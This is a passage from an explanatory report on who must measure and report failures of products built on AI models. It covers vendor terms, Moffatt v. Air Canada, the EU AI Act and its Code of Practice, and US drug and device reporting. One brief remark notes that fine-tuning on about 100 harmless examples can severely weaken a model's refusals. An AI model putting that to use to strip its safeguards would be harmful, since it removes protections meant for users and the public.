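|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether outputs are suitable | The customer | The customer | The customer, who also chooses safety settings |
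| Use of paying customers' text to improve models | No training | Only if the customer agrees | No |
| Promise about quality | None | The service will match its documentation | None |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees |
| Duty on customers to measure a failure rate | None | None | None |

OpenAI promised to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and to let them end the contract. Anthropic's customers can end their contract at any time and for any reason, but Anthropic does not promise to notify them of such updates. Even OpenAI's promise might not cover an update that made the model slightly more likely to confuse two applicants. OpenAI's customers could also request an independent audit report once a year, but the audits covered security and privacy controls, not how often its models made mistakes.

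OpenAI's indemnity was broader than Anthropic's because it required customers to cover claims related to any application they had built, even if they had followed all of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) later made users of its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and for oversight appropriate to the possible consequences.

Google prohibits some uses that Anthropic allows with human review. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit customers from using the API in clinical practice or to give medical advice. Customers are solely responsible for what their agents do and may not automatically bypass a request for human confirmation. Google may also review applications that use less restrictive safety settings.

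Google's general API terms (Google, 2021) say that it may monitor how customers use an API. Unusually, this can include accessing and using the customer's own product. If the screening assistant ran on Gemini, Google could in principle open an account, upload invented CVs and read the rejection emails. This would reveal failures that Google could not recognise in its API logs. But Google has no duty to run such tests, and the example it gives of this monitoring is a search for security problems.

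The cloud platforms are more explicit about testing. AWS (2025) requires customers who use AI for "consequential" decisions, including hiring or firing someone, to evaluate the risks, put suitable human oversight and testing in place, and give AWS information about their compliance on request. The policy also covers other companies' models, so a screening firm that rents Claude through Bedrock must follow both this policy and Anthropic's.

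Microsoft requires more of its customers than Anthropic does. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business AI services requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously" and to give users a way to report problems. Customers whose systems act with little human intervention must also have controls that detect anomalies and warn of failures.

A screening firm that did all this would have much of the information needed to estimate its failure rate, but it would not have to calculate the rate or send it to Microsoft. It might also build the reporting channel only for recruiters, since they are the product's users, in which case the applicants who receive the emails could not use it.

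### Is it fair to make operators responsible?

Operators know what their products are for, which is the strongest reason to make them responsible. They can also add safeguards that fit that purpose. For example, Anthropic could not run the screening firm's check on applicant numbers from its side of the API.

If Anthropic were responsible for every operator's product, it might also allow fewer of them. It might ban the riskiest uses that it cannot observe, as Google bans use in clinical practice. Some of the banned products might have been safer than the human work they would have replaced.

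Many operators buy access to a model because they have no machine learning specialists. Finding suitable test inputs was difficult in 13 of the 17 projects in Singapore's testing pilot, even though every organisation had help from a specialist firm. Operators also cannot inspect Claude's weights or training, and Anthropic's terms prohibit reverse engineering.

Faults in the model itself are particularly hard for one operator to find. Suppose a new version of Claude makes a certain mistake in 1 of every 2,000 requests across all recruitment products. A firm that checks 500 requests has a 22% chance of seeing it. If 100 firms each checked 500 requests and sent Anthropic their results, they would find about 25 cases, and Anthropic could then fix the model for everyone. The current terms don't require the firms to send these results or Anthropic to ask for them.

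Anthropic cannot easily check whether operators follow its rules. Its Safeguards Team monitors use of Claude, but a request to write a rejection email looks the same whether a recruiter considered the application for ten minutes or nobody read it. Anthropic would have to ask the operator which happened, and its terms do not commit it to asking regularly.

The contract therefore works reasonably well for failures that an operator causes and can recognise, such as a search that retrieves the wrong CV. It works less well for model faults that affect many products, because Anthropic is best able to fix them but may not hear about them.

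### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later cases

A contract between a developer and an operator does not settle who must compensate the person harmed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline had to compensate a customer misled by the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later told him the airline did not allow this.

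The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. According to *A Word of Caution*, a summary of the case by the law firm McMillan, the tribunal saw no difference between wrong information from a chatbot and wrong information on an ordinary web page. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare.

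Air Canada also relied on its contract with Moffatt, but the tribunal rejected that defence because the airline did not produce the relevant parts of the contract. An email thread among lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), quotes this part of the decision. In the thread, Steve Hedley called the case "a low-level decision" and its analysis rather superficial. McMillan points out that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI.

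The case offers little guidance on developers' liability, since Air Canada was the only respondent. It also applies only loosely to the screening assistant, where one company builds the product and another uses it. The airline's duty came from its relationship with its customer, and a job applicant deals with the employer, not the software firm. By similar reasoning, the employer might have to compensate the applicant first and then try to recover the money from the firm. If the firm blamed Claude, Anthropic's liability cap would limit what the firm could recover from Anthropic.

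Two later US rulings concerned companies further up the supply chain. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California decided in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Of the companies in these cases, Workday is in the position closest to the screening firm's.

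In May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed against Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app. This early ruling did not find either company liable. The mother alleged that Google had supplied part of the app's underlying technology and helped to integrate its models into the app, which would be much more involvement than selling access through an API.

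## How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives companies duties before a product goes on sale, whereas courts usually decide who pays after a failure. Some of these duties involve measuring how well the product works. The Act covers AI that companies sell or use in the EU, wherever they are based, so the screening firm would have to follow it if it had customers in France or Poland.

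### The roles

The Act, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, defines a provider as an organisation or person that makes or commissions an AI system or a general-purpose model and releases it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. One company can be both, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

For the screening assistant, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the finished system, and the employer is the deployer. (The Act also uses the word "operator", but for all of these companies and several others.)

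The firm's duties depend on whether its product is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A provider can avoid the high-risk rules for a listed system by documenting why it poses no significant risk. But this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks job applicants is very unlikely to qualify.

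| Article | Who has the duty | What they must measure or record | Whom they must tell | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Results of tests on the model | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model learn its abilities and limits | August 2025 |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Large-scale risks and serious incidents | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | August 2025 |
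| 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm | Authorities on request | December 2027 |
| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Accuracy | Deployers, in the instructions for use | December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Performance in real use | Authorities on request | December 2027 in practice |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | How the system operates | The provider; also the authorities after a serious incident | December 2027 |
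| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incidents | National authorities | December 2027 in practice |

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

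The delay covers Articles 9, 15, 25 and 26 but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so the monitoring and reporting duties probably do not apply to a hiring tool before then.

If the firm launches its assistant before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the firm makes a significant change to the assistant's design. Developers retire models often, so the firm will eventually have to replace the one its assistant uses. The amended Act does not specify whether this counts as a significant change, although a new model could alter the assistant's failure rate more than any other update.

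The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### What the developer must measure

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, including the test results. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* reproduces the part of a voluntary code on this documentation.

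Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum that these companies should receive. The list includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the maximum size of an input and some information about the training data, but not an error rate. The screening firm could receive everything on the list without learning how often the model confuses two applicants. The authorities can ask the developer for more, including test results, but the developer may have run all of its tests on the model alone, outside any product.

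Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of widespread harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost certainly exceed this threshold.

The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it, and assess the systemic risks that could come from its development or use. It must also "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider can't track an incident in a product it doesn't know about, so the effect of this duty depends largely on how hard the provider has to look for incidents.

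### The Code of Practice

The most detailed answer is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A developer that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

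Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor their models after release. If a signatory has products of its own that use the model, it must include them. For other companies' products, it has to take into account a list of eleven example methods but can choose among them. The methods include:

- collecting feedback from end users
- providing incident forms and anonymous reporting channels
- watching public forums, social media and software repositories for patterns of use
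- analysing inputs and outputs, or data about them, in ways that protect privacy
- collecting information about breaches of the model's terms of use.

Anthropic could therefore monitor Claude closely in its own app and rely on a feedback form for everything else. It would then have good data on the use it can see and scattered complaints from the rest, so its evidence would be lopsided in the same way as a sample of first-party traffic.

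The difference matters less for the four risks that the code requires all signatories to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A single report of a model helping someone make a nerve agent would be alarming however often the model had been used. Signatories also have to consider other risks, including those to privacy and non-discrimination, but treat them as systemic only if they come from the model's most advanced abilities. Disclosing one applicant's medical leave to another would be unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

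Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, but they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the developer's uncertainties and assumptions about how other companies will build the model into their products. This is useful because an assumption such as "most operators will keep a person in the loop" is easier to question once it is in writing.

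Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds, for example because the way products use the model has materially changed. Suppose Anthropic assumed that few hiring tools could send emails by themselves, and a year later most of them could. That might be grounds for an update if the change increased a systemic risk. Anthropic could notice the change from the tool descriptions in requests to its own API, but a developer whose model runs on other companies' servers might never find out. Signatories must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

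The code allows for this limit in Measure 10.1, which has signatories document only what they know about how products integrate their model.

Under Measure 9.1, signatories look for incidents in other companies' products by checking sources such as police reports, the news and research papers. They also tell downstream companies and users about any direct reporting channels, to make incidents easier to report. The screening firm could use such a channel, but it has not signed the code, so the code does not bind it.

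Samwald and colleagues point out that someone may overwrite or lose the evidence before a developer hears of an incident, which is a good reason to set this up in advance.

Signatories to the code must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. These evaluators can find faults that the developer missed, but they don't get access to the screening firm's index or email tool.

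### What the screening firm must measure

The firm's duties come much closer to estimating a failure rate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the full Act with the changes marked, contains Articles 9 and 15, which the July amendment did not change.

Under Article 9, the firm has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the firm needs at least a rough idea of how often each harm will occur. Before selling the assistant, the firm also has to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the product's purpose.

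The firm could meet this requirement by choosing a threshold of 1 disclosure in 1,000 requests and completing 3,000 independent test requests with no disclosures. The Act sets no threshold, sample size or confidence level. If the firm decided that 1 in 20 was acceptable, 59 requests without a disclosure would be enough for 95% confidence. An authority could object that the threshold was unsuitable for a hiring tool, but only after asking for the file.

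No outside body has to check the firm's figures before the assistant goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require independent assessment, so the provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment.

Article 15 requires the firm to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how the firm measured it. This is the closest the Act comes to making a company publish a failure rate. But the firm chooses the measure, so it might report that the assistant agrees with experienced recruiters 92% of the time, and an employer would learn nothing from that figure about disclosures.

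After launch, the firm must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the assistant's performance for as long as it is in use, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72*. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data must show whether the assistant still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, so a firm that declared 92% agreement would have to find out if the figure fell to 80%.

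The firm could do this by reviewing a random sample of sessions each month, but the Act does not require random sampling. It could instead study the sessions its customers complained about, which would reveal faults but not the failure rate. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and it isn't yet clear how an authority would apply that test to a small firm.

The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The amended Act replaces this power with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The European Parliament and Council argue that this lets companies tailor monitoring to their own organisation. But the makers of two hiring tools may then count different failures in different units, which would make their results hard to compare or combine.

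### What the employer must do

The employer's duties are lighter than the firm's, but it has information that the firm lacks. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the employer's duties. The employer must follow the firm's instructions, have people with the training and authority to do so oversee the assistant, and monitor how the assistant operates. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them.

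The employer monitors the assistant "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the firm largely decides what its customers look for. If the firm asks recruiters in the instructions to compare a sample of emails with the applicants' files each month, the employer will have to take that seriously, but if the instructions cover only the ranking of candidates, the employer could follow them carefully without ever reading an email.

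The employer must also keep the assistant's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, and the firm has a similar duty for any logs it controls. If someone complains after six weeks, there should still be a record of what happened, even though Anthropic normally keeps API text for only about a month. The logs must help to trace faults, but they need not contain the full text of every email.

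If the employer finds a serious incident, it must tell the firm immediately and then the authorities. It informs the firm of ordinary failures "where relevant". An employer that corrected a few bad drafts each week might reasonably think them too minor to mention, even though the firm would need them to calculate a failure rate. The firm would do better to build a failure count into the product than to rely on each customer to report.

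Sharing data is particularly difficult when the failure is discrimination. Suppose an employer uses the assistant on 200 men and 200 women, and it shortlists 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that Fairly AI required when it tested an interview tool in Singapore. But even if the assistant treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 19% of the time. If fifty employers had the same result and the firm combined their data, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Only the firm could do this, because each employer sees only its own applicants.

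The same calculation for ethnicity needs data that EU privacy law protects more strictly. A new Article 4a lets companies process such data to detect bias if they meet certain conditions, including not passing the data to anyone else. An employer could apparently use the article to measure bias among its own applicants but not to send their records to the firm. The employer could probably still share totals, such as the number of shortlisted applicants in each group. Developers may also use Article 4a, but it does not require them to look for bias.

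### When a company becomes a provider

An employer can become a provider without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer whose HR department started using a general chat app to rank applicants could fall under the third. It would then need its own tests, accuracy figures and monitoring plan, and might not realise this.

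The company that originally supplied the system must help the new provider. Since the July amendment, this help explicitly includes technical access for testing and information about known limitations and failure modes. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Anthropic's usage policy allows hiring uses if a qualified person reviews the recommendations, so Anthropic would probably need to add a clearer exclusion to avoid the duty.

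The screening firm, by contrast, buys a model and builds a new system around it. Article 25(4) requires the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The firm could ask for failure rates with retrieved documents, or for advance notice of changes in the model's behaviour, which Anthropic's main commercial terms do not promise. A small customer may have little power to get what it asks for, but under the amended Act a supplier that breaks this rule can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

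The requirement for an agreement does not apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless those tools are general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open general-purpose model therefore seems to need an agreement with its developer, even though the two may never have been in contact. A licence might serve as that agreement if it covered the right information.

All of this information goes from the developer to the firm. Like Anthropic's terms, Article 25 does not require the firm to send its failure counts back to the developer, although the written agreement could require it.

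### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

Because fine-tuning changes the model itself, a screening firm that does it may become a model provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

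The screening firm would use far less than one third of the computing used to train the original model. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The firm trains on 500 past decisions of about 2,000 tokens each, three times over, for a total of 3 million tokens. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computing, so the firm would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach one third, or 1.7 million times as many as it uses.

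The computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's failure rate, since fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken the model's refusals. Adding prompts, retrieval or tools involves no training, so it can never make an operator a model provider, however much it changes the failure rate.

The threshold is easier to defend as a rule for who should write the documentation. The documentation for a general-purpose model covers things like its architecture and training data, and thousands of small firms could add nothing to it. The threshold also leaves no large gap for high-risk products, because Articles 9 and 15 require the firm to test the finished system, including any fine-tuning.

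The Act leaves a gap in testing for products that are not high-risk. A company could fine-tune a model for a recipe app or an online shop and weaken its refusals without being a model provider or the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer would have tested its own version, but the Act would not require anyone to test the fine-tuned one. A signatory of the code is supposed to make its safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks, but it does not have to check each customer's copy.

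### Serious incidents

From December 2027, the screening firm will also have to report the worst failures. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

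Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

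The medical-leave email breaches a right, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that providers report such breaches only if they interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. One misdirected email would fall well short of that. The draft gives no number, so it is hard to tell whether sixty would be enough.

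The Commission justifies the limit on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The limit is sensible for an early-warning system, but it means the reports will not provide a count of failures, since they will mostly leave out common, moderately harmful mistakes. EU data protection law may still require the employer to notify a privacy regulator of the email within 72 hours, but that report would go to a different authority.

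Discrimination is poorly suited to incident reporting because it rarely shows up in a single case. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether the assistant would have shortlisted someone of another ethnicity with the same CV. The firm would have to compare shortlisting rates across many applicants to discover a problem it could report.

The deadlines give firms an incentive not to look for incidents, since the 15 days start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of one. Article 72's duty to monitor is meant to prevent this. But if the authorities seldom inspect monitoring plans, a firm that monitors carefully could report more incidents than a careless competitor and look worse for it. The reports do not have to include how many people used the product, so an outsider could not correct for this.

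National authorities pass every report on to the Commission. The Commission also receives developers' Article 55 reports through the AI Office, and it supervises most products whose model and system come from the same company, such as Anthropic's own chat app. It could therefore be the first to notice that products from ten firms failed in the same way because they used the same model, provided the firms named the model in their reports. The code requires developers to identify the model in their reports, but Article 73 does not specifically require firms to do so.

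### An ordinary customer-service chatbot

Most products built on a model are not high-risk. An airline's chatbot that answers questions about fares and baggage is a typical example. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* places chatbots under Article 50, which deals with transparency. The article's main requirement is that people should know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

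The AI Act does not require anyone to measure how often the airline's chatbot is wrong. Articles 9, 15, 72 and 73 do not apply to this chatbot, so the company that built it does not have to test its accuracy, monitor it or report incidents. Article 26 does not require the airline to monitor it. Under Article 53, the model's developer has to document tests of the model. If the model has systemic risk, the developer also has to look for large-scale dangers, but these do not include wrong answers about bereavement fares.

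However, the same software would be high-risk if the airline used it to screen job applicants. If the chatbot were part of a very large online platform, the platform would have to assess its risks under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

The case for leaving ordinary chatbots alone is that each mistake usually does limited harm and the customer often notices it. When Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada for a refund, he found out that the chatbot advice he had relied on was wrong, and he got compensation without any AI law. Requiring every small business with a chatbot to run thousands of tests would be expensive and might prevent little harm.

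But the Act classifies products by their use, not by how many people they affect. If an airline's chatbot has 500,000 conversations a year and gives wrong information about fares in 1% of them, 5,000 customers get a wrong answer. Few of them will go to a tribunal. The screening assistant has 12,000 sessions a year and comes with a monitoring plan, while the airline may know only how many people complained. Even if a notice had identified the chatbot as an AI, Moffatt would not have known which of its answers to doubt.

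### Criticisms and enforcement

Companies' main complaint about the high-risk rules was that they could not prepare for them. The European Parliament and Council accepted that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and delayed the rules. The delay for hiring tools is 16 months, during which many employers will rely on products whose makers have no duty under the Act to measure accuracy. The delay is easier to justify if the standards, once published, specify how to test, because a firm that had to comply without them might have chosen whichever metric made its product look best.

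Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code is much more detailed than Article 55, but signing is optional, and the provisions on other companies' products are among the least demanding in it. A stronger criticism would be that the code requires too little monitoring of those products, since a developer can satisfy Measure 3.5 without a single randomly sampled session from an operator.

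Scholars have criticised the reporting rules as vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the Act with the OECD's work on AI incidents and questions whether everyone will apply the same threshold for "serious". The Commission's draft guidance partly addresses this with examples and definitions. Under it, a drop in accuracy can be the start of a serious incident, and a wrongly refused loan is a form of indirect harm. Providers would still have to guess what "large scale" means. Two providers whose hiring tools have identical faults could easily report different numbers of incidents because their lawyers interpret that term differently.

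*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a taxonomy that separates companies that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it into a product. The screening firm may do both, and the Act treats it simply as the provider of the finished system. It helps that one company answers for everything in the product, but the firm also becomes responsible for measuring the effects of a base model it cannot inspect. This is why its written agreement with the developer matters so much.

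It is too early to judge these rules by their results. The Commission gained its powers to request information from developers, demand access to their models and order recalls only four months ago. The duties that would require the screening firm to measure its own failures will not take effect for another year.

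## How drug and device makers learn of harm they cannot see

Like AI developers, drug companies never meet most of the people who use their products. A drug company knows how many tablets it has shipped but not what happened to the patients who took them. Governments have long had systems for reporting harm to manufacturers, and several recent proposals would copy parts of these systems for AI. The US rules for drugs and medical devices are useful to compare because only the device rules require hospitals to report.

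### A drug report

In early 1998, a 74-year-old woman in Mississippi went into hospital with kidney failure. She had rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can damage the kidneys. For 15 days she had been taking cerivastatin, a new cholesterol-lowering drug, along with an older one, gemfibrozil. She recovered. *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (Psaty, Furberg and colleagues, 2004) reports that hers was one of seven similar cases that reached the manufacturer, Bayer, within about 100 days of cerivastatin's US launch.

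US doctors and patients can report a suspected drug reaction to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its MedWatch programme. No federal rule requires doctors to do so. Reports like these, from people who happened to notice a harm, are called spontaneous reports.

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the online text of the federal rule, requires a manufacturer that hears from any source of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected to tell the FDA within 15 calendar days. Serious reactions include those that kill, disable or put someone in hospital. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it. The company must also investigate, and it has another 15 days to report anything new it learns.

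Other reactions go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual. Bayer added rhabdomyolysis to cerivastatin's warnings in July 1998. Under the current rule, a case like the Mississippi woman's would be urgent before such a warning was added, but an identical case a month after the addition could wait for the next quarterly report.

Each report includes the patient's age, the dose, the dates of treatment, the lot number and any other medicines the patient was taking. It also records whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when they started again, which helps in judging whether the drug caused it. A code replaces the patient's name. The company must keep its records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug if the company doesn't keep them or doesn't report. Filing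 a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm.

Reporting harm takes some of the doctor's time, and the manufacturer pays the staff who investigate and file reports. The FDA's own monitoring depends on what Congress allows it to spend. From 1992, drug companies paid fees towards faster approvals, but while cerivastatin was on sale, the law barred the FDA from spending those fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress has since lifted that ban.

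### A device report

An infusion pump in a hospital may give a patient far too much of a drug. Since the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, hospitals have had to report some of these events, as FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* explains. Before that, only manufacturers and importers had to report them.

The hospital's deadline starts when a member of its medical staff learns of the event. If the patient died, the hospital has ten working days to tell both the FDA and the pump's manufacturer. If the patient survived with a serious injury, the hospital tells only the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who made the pump. It has to report even if a nurse set the pump wrongly, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) counts user error as one way a device can contribute to harm. This makes sense because a pump that many nurses set wrongly may have a badly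 designed screen.

The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. The hospital isn't expected to work out why the pump failed. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the manufacturer to obtain any information the hospital left out and evaluate the cause.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or patient | Any suspected harm | FDA or manufacturer | None (voluntary) |
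| Drug manufacturer | Serious and unexpected reactions | FDA | 15 calendar days |
| Drug manufacturer | Other reactions | FDA | Quarterly for three years, then yearly |
| Hospital | Death linked to a device | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury linked to a device | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Device manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
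| Device manufacturer | Events that need urgent action to protect the public | FDA | 5 working days |

The device rules have two gaps that matter for AI. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital does not have to report a pump malfunction that a nurse catches in time. The manufacturer has to report a malfunction that could kill someone next time, but only if it hears about it. The second gap is that doctors' offices are exempt from reporting, even if they use the same devices.

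Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports. The summary lists each event but not how many patients used the device, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

### What a pile of reports can show

A single report seldom proves that a drug caused a reaction, but thousands of reports can show that a reaction turns up unusually often with one drug. A common measure of this is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose a database contains these reports:

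| | Mention the reaction | Mention only other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The odds that a report on drug A mentions the reaction are 20 to 180. For the other drugs, they are 100 to 9,900. The ratio of the two is:

(20 / 180) / (100 / 9,900) = 11

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.7 to 18, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Safety staff call such a result a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people took either drug, which makes it attractive for AI products. It could be used to compare complaints about products built on one model with complaints about products built on other models.

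The figure of 11 doesn't show how often the reaction happens. The 20 reports would represent 1 patient in 500 if 10,000 people took drug A, but 1 in 500,000 if 10 million did. Both rates count only reported cases. *Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program*, a study at a university hospital, points out that neither the number of patients with the reaction nor the number who took the drug is known.

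The ratio can also change when the risk has not. Suppose a news story claims that drug A causes headaches, and 1,800 more people report headaches. The reaction now appears in 20 of 2,000 reports, so the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears. News coverage of the reaction itself could raise the ratio. A developer whose chatbot is in the news might receive thousands of complaints about its tone, which would hide a small cluster of complaints about disclosed medical records.

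### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir's review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covered 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked hard for reactions and then checked how many were in the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing from those systems. Among studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

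Multiplying the number of reports doesn't give a reliable count of reactions, because nobody knows in advance what share of a new drug's reactions will be reported. If 6% are reported, 12 reports would mean about 200 reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, the share reported ranged from 2% to 18%, so the same 12 reports could mean anywhere from about 67 to 600 reactions.

A legal duty to report doesn't ensure that harm gets reported. Swiss health professionals must report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, found that four Swiss hospitals sent an average of 18 reports a year from 2018 to 2022. They estimate that drug reactions cause roughly 500 admissions a year at those hospitals, so fewer than 4% led to a report.

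Some doctors don't know they have to report adverse drug reactions. Germany's professional code requires it, but only 43% of general practitioners surveyed there knew this, according to *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, would be hard for a hospital to overlook. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme.

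Weber and colleagues had more success when they stopped relying on doctors to remember. They searched the hospitals' diagnosis codes for admissions that a drug might have caused, read 814 patient files, and confirmed and reported 200 cases from half a year of admissions. Checking a file took about a minute and compiling and sending a report took about eight, so each report took roughly 12 minutes, including the time spent on irrelevant files.

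### Cerivastatin and rofecoxib

Spontaneous reports revealed the danger of cerivastatin quickly, even though many cases were missing. Of the first six US cases, five were in patients also taking gemfibrozil. Psaty and colleagues calculated that if 1.5% of cerivastatin users took both drugs, the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 220 million. Under-reporting could hardly explain it unless doctors were vastly more likely to report patients who took both.

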